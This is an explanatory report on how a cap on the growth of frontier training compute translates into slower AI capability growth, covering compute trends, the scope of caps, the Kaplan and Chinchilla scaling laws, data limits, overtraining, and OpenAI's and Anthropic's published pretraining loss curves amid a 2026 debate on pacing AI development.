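# Converting a Cap on Training-Compute Growth into Expected AI Capability Growth

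## What a compute growth cap limits and how it is converted into capability growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A cap on training-compute growth limits the factor by which the compute used to train the largest models may rise each year. Because it limits an input, it doesn't specify how much more capable the models may become. Converting the cap into expected capability growth takes several steps, each with its own evidence and disputes.

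Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. Its remaining error is the pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this quantity as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Both stages use compute, so a cap has to cover both. Otherwise, a developer could move operations from pretraining to RL.

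### How compute is counted and how fast it has grown

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at full speed, and somewhat fewer in practice. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, allows a company to use either a chip-based estimate like this one or a more exact formula based on the model's design. It counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. It excludes operations that the computer repeats only to save memory, as well as those used to train versions of the model that the company later discarded.

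The newest estimate of the trend comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the central estimate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. An earlier analysis, cited in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), put growth at fourfold to fivefold a year over the preceding decade.

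When compute grows this fast, multiples are more informative than absolute amounts. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP would double a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but add only 0.2% to Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's records at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers therefore describe growth in multiples or in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 OOM, because 10^0.7 ≈ 5. The gains from extra compute also follow its multiples far more closely than its absolute increases.

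Growth in training compute may slow even without a cap. Developers have enlarged their training runs by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. They could compensate with more chips, but any estimate of a cap's effect depends on a forecast of uncapped growth, and the forecast of 5 times a year could be too high.

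### A target of 0.2 OOM a year

In 2023 Cleo Nardo proposed a concrete cap, modelled on the 2°C goal in the Paris climate agreement: humanity should hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 to 2050. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested the number. To turn it into an annual compute multiplier, written *m*, raise ten to that power:

*m* = 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58

The largest run may thus grow by 58 percent a year. Nardo also set a starting level, so that in year *Y* no model may use more than 10^(24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)) FLOP, counting every operation since its training began. The limit for 2026 is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 80 times as much. But the rate and the starting level are separate choices, so a government adopting the target now could keep the rate and start from today's largest run.

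The table sets the target beside three growth rates from Epoch AI. The last column compounds each rate over five years.

| Quantity | Annual multiplier | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 21 months | 7 times |
| Largest run under the 0.2 OOM target | 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months | 10 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | 98 times |
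| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125 times |

The cap reduces compute growth by half an OOM a year relative to the recent trend. The largest permitted run would be about 3.2 times smaller than the uncapped one after one year and about 310 times smaller after five. An increase in compute that now takes developers one year would take three and a half. AI progress would slow to two-sevenths of its present speed only if training compute were its sole source.

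The target growth rate is slightly higher than the rate at which chips improve, so a developer could use its whole allowance while raising spending on its largest run by only about 6 percent a year. Epoch AI finds that training costs now grow 3.5-fold annually. The computing power of new chips would still grow faster than the largest permitted run, and how the surplus is used would depend on what else counts toward the cap.

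### One training run or all research

Nardo's rule applies to each model separately. A rule of this kind does not limit the compute that developers use to run experiments, generate synthetic training data, serve customers or run their own models in-house. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run of a year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the compute that goes into all released models. The share was 46 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15 percent for Minerva, the largest model of 2022. For 2025 and 2026, they assume that training released models takes 40 percent of all AI compute. Together, these assumptions imply that the largest run takes between 2 and 20 percent of all AI compute.

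A broader cap would cover all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training, and any internal use of models to support these activities as part of this work. In the paper's example accounts for a hypothetical company, such work takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent.

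Capping only the largest training run soon has very different effects from capping the whole research programme. Suppose a laboratory devotes 100 units of compute to capabilities research, 20 of them to its largest run, and its supply of chips grows 2.5 times a year, in line with chip sales. If a cap of 0.2 OOM a year applies to the run alone, then after three years the run has grown to about 80 units and everything else from 80 units to about 1,480. If the same cap applies to the whole programme, the run and the experiments together come to about 400 units. With no cap and unchanged proportions, everything other than the run would have reached 1,250 units, so the cap on the run alone would leave more compute for experiments than no cap would. Much of the difference between the two caps depends on how far extra experiments lead to better algorithms, which is a separate question.

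Recent evidence suggests that the size of a single training run only loosely indicates a model's capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and argued that regulators should not look only at the size of single runs. The figure includes the RL stage, according to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Even so, a cap that starts from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not have restricted a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Its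 developer could have increased its compute fivefold at once before the annual limit began to bind.

The broad cap is harder to administer because someone has to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their projects and that experts would apply in much the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does but would leave no room to expand safety research.

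A cap's effect also depends on which companies it covers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together, and that the five best-resourced developers combined probably used under half. A broad cap on only those five would leave much of the world's AI hardware uncapped.

Some proposals limit the share of compute used for capabilities work rather than the growth of compute. In an AI Futures Project blog post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies limit capabilities work to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI systems, by one year. Under such a rule, capabilities compute drops once, by a factor of about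 four in their example, and may then grow as fast as the company's total compute. A growth cap instead takes away little compute in the first months and more every year after that.

### The steps from compute to risk

Once the scope is settled, the first step is to calculate the permitted compute. If the largest training run starts at *C*₀ and can grow by at most a factor of *m* each year, the limit after *t* years is *C*₀ × *m*^*t*. A developer may use less than this.

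The second quantity is effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. If algorithms and data have improved since a reference date so that a given result takes a third of the operations, effective compute is three times actual compute. The growth factors for actual compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their OOMs add. If the algorithmic gain were threefold every year, to use an illustrative figure, effective compute would grow by about 1.18 OOM a year on the recent trend and by 0.68 OOM under the 0.2 OOM target. The cap removes 71 percent of the growth in actual compute but, in this example, only 42 percent of the growth in effective compute. This calculation assumes that the cap does not affect the algorithmic gain, an assumption researchers dispute.

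Effective compute then has to become a measure of the model itself. One option is pretraining loss, which scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, tie closely to compute. The other is a capability index, a single number that statisticians estimate from results on many tests. Loss is the more regular of the two, but it misses whatever RL adds. The omission can be large. Epoch AI's own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, a habit they acquire largely through RL.)

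An index value must still be converted into performance on tasks that people care about, such as writing software or finding security flaws. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two methods. The direct method fits a benchmark score to the logarithm of training compute. The indirect method first predicts a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head comparisons between models, and then fits an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The curve is S-shaped because a score cannot fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. An increase in general ability that raises a score by 20 points in the middle of the range may barely change it near either end.

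Risk comes last, and it depends on more than the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Two models with equal scores can therefore carry different risks, and slower capability growth lowers risk only to the extent that people use the extra time.

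### The debate over pacing in late 2026

Until recently, mainly forecasters were interested in this conversion. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Their definition is based on capability, but compute is what an inspector can most easily count. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed three things the public should be able to track, including how compute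 is allocated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI urged laboratories in November to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

The laboratories have not agreed on which measure to limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, praising loss as a research tool but objecting to it as the basis for a limit, partly because it does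 not account for RL. These proposals place the limit at different points between compute and capability, so comparing their strictness requires converting one into another. The comparison also changes over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a lower loss each year with the same compute.

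## From training compute to pretraining loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The standard pretraining loss is cross-entropy loss. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that did come next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

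Suppose a model gives the last three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00, and the average is 1.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, here about 5.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Two models' losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

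### The Kaplan law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets.) They found that if developers choose the best model size for each compute budget *C*, the loss *L* follows a power law:

*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05

Doubling compute reduces the loss by 3.4 percent, and a tenfold increase reduces it by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

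They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. They estimated that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the amount of training text only as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as much text.

### The Chinchilla law

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached different advice from more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. The formula they fitted takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

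*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | pretraining loss at the end of training | |
| *N* | number of parameters | |
| *D* | number of training tokens, each seen once | |
| *E* | floor: the loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 |
| *A*, *a* | size and rate of decline of the loss due to a finite model | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| *B*, *b* | size and rate of decline of the loss due to finite data | 410.7 and 0.28 |

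The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could continue in several ways, and no amount of training would let a model always predict which one the writer chose. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the exponents to four decimal places (0.3392 and 0.2849), the formula gives it a size term of 0.085 and a data term of 0.142, so its reducible loss is 0.227 out of a total of 1.92.

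To get from this formula to compute, one more relation is needed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. So *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. At the best split, shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives this condition:

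*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*

The two reducible terms therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows. For both to shrink by a factor *r*, the model has to grow by *r*^(1/*a*) and the data by *r*^(1/*b*). Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow by *r*^(1/*a* + 1/*b*). Solving for *r* shows what a compute multiplier *m* achieves:

*r* = *m*^(*ab*/(*a* + *b*))

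The rounded values give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) derives the same expression and gets 0.155 from the unrounded values. It also reports 0.178 for the refit of the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The calculations below use 0.155 unless otherwise noted.

Because *a* and *b* are close, the best model size and the best amount of data grow at similar rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this closeness as the reason the ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly constant. Practitioners use Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

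### What a compute multiplier does to loss

Multiplying compute by *m* multiplies the reducible loss by *m*^−0.155. The table applies this to four multipliers: the 0.2 OOM target, a doubling, the midpoint of the older fourfold-to-fivefold estimate of the trend, and a tenfold increase. The third column starts from Chinchilla's loss of 1.92, and the last column repeats the multiplier every year for five years.

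| Compute multiplier | Reducible loss left | Total loss, starting from 1.920 | Reducible loss left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 93% | 1.904 | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.897 | 58% |
| 4.5 | 79% | 1.873 | 31% |
| 10 | 70% | 1.852 | 17% |

The fraction of reducible loss removed by a given multiple of compute doesn't depend on the starting budget. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, and so does going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. This makes the law convenient for judging a growth cap, since multiplying compute by a constant factor each year cuts reducible loss by a constant percentage each year. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute. If their methods stayed the same, developers would get there in 2.8 years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, and in 9.7 years under the 0.2 OOM target.

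Each tenfold increase in training compute removes 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute reductions shrink and a chart of total loss flattens. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.227, three successive tenfold increases remove 0.068, 0.048 and 0.033, while adding 9, 90 and 900 times the original compute budget.

These percentages depend on a long extrapolation, since Grok 4 used nearly 900 times as much compute as Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula closely matches the runs used to fit it but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger runs.

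### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Chinchilla's test results suggest that a decline in loss from 1.92 to 1.90 matters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. By their formula, Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens lowers total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, or 2.4 percent, and reducible loss by 17 percent. Gopher's developers would have needed about 3.3 times the compute to get the same reduction by scaling up alone. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

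An average over all tokens can hide a large improvement on a few of them. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. If one token in a hundred depends on a difficult inference, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 1 to 60 percent, the average loss falls by only 0.04, even though the model now usually gets the inference right. Small differences also accumulate over long passages. A model with a loss 0.05 lower per token assigns about 150 times as much probability to a typical 100-token passage.

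Pretraining loss is more reliable for judging the effect of compute within one training recipe than for ranking models trained with different recipes. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on how loss on one set of text relates to loss on another task, while model size and optimiser settings matter little. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ in only one training setting and finds cases in which the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

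### Why the two laws disagree

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to total loss, while Chinchilla's 0.155 applies only to the reducible part, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out. If reducible loss is about a third of the total, as it may be for small models, the two laws give the same slope. Pearce and Song checked this by simulating Kaplan's small models with the Chinchilla formula and fitting a curve with no irreducible-loss term. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to Kaplan's. For Chinchilla, reducible loss is only 12 percent of the total, so doubling compute lowers total loss by 1.2 percent, compared with 3.4 percent under the Kaplan law. Anyone who applies the Kaplan law to today's largest runs will therefore probably overstate the reduction in total loss that a cap prevents.

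The other disagreement is about how to divide compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of parameter updates during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from Kaplan's raw fit, in which model size grows as *C*^0.88 (the published 0.73 includes a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates). On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

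| Change to the method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. It accounts for about 10 percent of the operations in the study's larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest, so leaving it out distorts the trend. Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mostly by algebra. They left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and looked only at small models, and the Chinchilla formula then produced exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

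Developers who followed the mistaken advice wasted a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 switching to the Chinchilla split was worth as much as 3.7 times the compute, and that the gain grows with scale. Correcting this one ratio can therefore be worth almost three years of compute growth under the 0.2 OOM target.

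### When fresh text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. If model size and data grow equally, the number of tokens required grows with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires 2.2 times as many tokens each year, while the 0.2 OOM target requires 1.26 times as many. After five years, the requirement has grown 56-fold at the fivefold rate and about threefold under the target. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says web text grows by only about 3 percent a year. An older projection, repeated in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), was that public text would run out by 2028.

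A larger model can only partly make up for missing data. In the Chinchilla example, even an infinitely large model would not reduce the data term of 0.142. Developers can instead train on the same text several times, with each full pass called an epoch. Under a widely used 2023 scaling law, the first repeats are almost as good as fresh text, and later ones are progressively less useful but never harmful.

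Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repeating training data can do harm. Beyond some point, a model starts to memorise its training text and its loss on new text rises. This happens sooner in larger models. They added a penalty for this effect to the Chinchilla formula and tested the new formula with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the original formula, which treats repeated text as new, the optimum was 700 million parameters and ten epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. Under their version, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which lowered perplexity to 17.7.

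*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes a plateau rather than a rise. It estimates how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth relative to a fresh one. That value falls with model size, the amount of fresh data relative to model size, and the number of repeats. The paper's extrapolation supports the common advice to stop at about four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. Larger models should be trained with fewer repeats, and paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. The paper's constants for fresh text imply a compute exponent of 0.17, close to the refitted Chinchilla value.

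Part of the difference between a plateau and a rise may come from training settings. Qin's team tuned weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual level cut their penalty by about 70 percent. Kim and colleagues combined much stronger weight decay with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this recipe needs about a fifth of the data to match the standard recipe's best loss. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier advice is flawed because researchers kept such settings fixed as models grew.

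Less selective filtering also helps. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), training on a broad range of good text reached a loss of 2.33, while repeating only the best text gave 2.80. Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than a few billion parameters, and it leaves out much of the synthetic text that developers now produce. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that laboratories use such text widely, but they did not test whether it can expand a training set without hurting performance.

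A data shortage narrows the gap between the capped and uncapped futures, because uncapped developers need fresh text much sooner and would lose more of their expected gain to training on repeated text. If text is scarce, the simple formula therefore overstates how much extra loss a cap causes.

### Small models trained on far more data

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given training budget, but developers often "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it many more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Patel and Han put frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio and attribute this to the cost of running models, both for users and during RL.

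Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. A small model can make several attempts at a problem with the compute a large model uses for one. If a small model succeeds 20 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of including at least one success. With the same compute, a model ten times as large gets only one attempt, which might have a 50 percent chance of success. When they included the compute for these attempts in the budget, the best models were much smaller and more heavily trained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They confirmed the pattern by training such models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice someone still has to recognise the right answer.

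Overtraining by a constant factor raises the reducible loss at every budget but does not change the exponent, so the percentages in the table still hold for a developer who keeps the same degree of overtraining. But a developer under a cap could overtrain less. At Chinchilla's budget, moving from 2,000 tokens per parameter back to 20 would lower the loss as much as multiplying compute by 2.4, or by 5.7 with the refitted constants. Under the 0.2 OOM target, that is a one-time gain worth roughly two to four years of permitted growth. The model would be ten times as large and need about ten times as much compute to generate each token. Since RL requires a model to generate a lot of text, the larger model would use more of any allowance that covers RL.

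## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves show

Frontier laboratories used to keep their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders could test scaling laws only on small or older models. Then, on 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained with RL. Pachocki argues that pretraining is the source of the intelligence in modern AI and that developers' other methods mostly harness it.

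OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1 between those two points.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the losses by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

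A single slope describes the earlier period poorly. The loss fell by about 0.09 between late 2022 and May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o with a loss of 0.904. At 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by only about 0.07 by February 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI's loss dropped early, stayed nearly flat for most of three years and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

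Forecasts depend heavily on which slope continues. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate and in roughly three years at the earlier one.

### Why the fall in loss sped up

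During the flat years, OpenAI's loss fell less than half as fast as it should have if pretraining compute was growing fivefold a year. If the loss can fall to 0.68, the reducible part of GPT-4o's loss was at least 0.22. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, fivefold compute growth should then have lowered the loss by about 0.05 in the first year, even without better methods. This check is rough because the exponent comes from general text rather than code, but it suggests that OpenAI's pretraining runs weren't growing at the usual rate.

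In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) explains both periods by arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in about March 2026, produced a model codenamed Spud. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 and that a very large training run takes three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used its accumulated chips for a few larger runs. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

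The share of the fall that larger runs could explain depends on the loss floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The table shows how much more compute a developer would need to reduce the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 with unchanged methods, again using the exponent of 0.155.

| Assumed floor | Compute multiple needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 63 |

Two postponed years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 25. That could account for the whole fall if the floor is below about 0.54. If the floor is higher, OpenAI must also have improved its methods or increased its compute more than 25-fold.

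Better algorithms and data lower the loss without larger runs. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that these gains can be large. Changes in data could affect OpenAI's curve especially strongly, because a model trained on more code usually predicts code better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

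AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. The evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since that month, and that METR thinks AI probably helped cause the change. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic just adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI, whose capability scores had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. RL can't directly explain a drop in the loss of base models, but the comparison is a reason not to treat every sharp bend in a curve as a sign of AI-assisted research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist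 thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He worries, among other things, that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov offers some evidence against this concern in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three measures correlated strongly, and each had much the same relationship with capability. But OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of those models did. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

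A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also distort the curve. OpenAI increased its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its curve understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The early years would then look too flat, but a change in 2024 can't by itself produce a sudden fall in 2026.

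The ECI and a second capability index, the MCI, show no matching break in 2026. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures a model's predictions one at a time, but on a benchmark test the model can reason for thousands of tokens before it answers. Two models with the same loss could therefore gain very different amounts from more time to think. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

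Each explanation has different consequences for a cap on training compute, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it would mean for a compute cap | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | A cap would prevent much of the faster fall | Training FLOP for each model, with all the losses close to one scaling law |
| Better algorithms or data | Loss would keep falling under a cap, unless the cap also slowed research | Lower loss at equal FLOP when developers train small models with 2024 and 2026 methods |
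| Delayed research arriving at once | The recent rate would be temporary, and projecting it forward would exaggerate what a cap prevents | A flatter slope in the next few models, and dates showing when each method was ready |
| AI-assisted research | Loss could fall faster and faster at constant compute, so the effect would depend on whether the cap covers research | Comparisons of research output with and without AI help |
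| Measurement artefact | Neither slope would be a sound basis for a forecast | Loss on several kinds of new text, corrected for the tokenizer |

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and the most useful addition would be training compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods.

### Anthropic's curve and the effect of reinforcement learning

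The Anthropic loss curve that Kaplan published on 4 December runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and the loss falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Kaplan also compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the following examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
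| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Most of that gain must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, above all RL. A cap on loss alone, set at 0.89, would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

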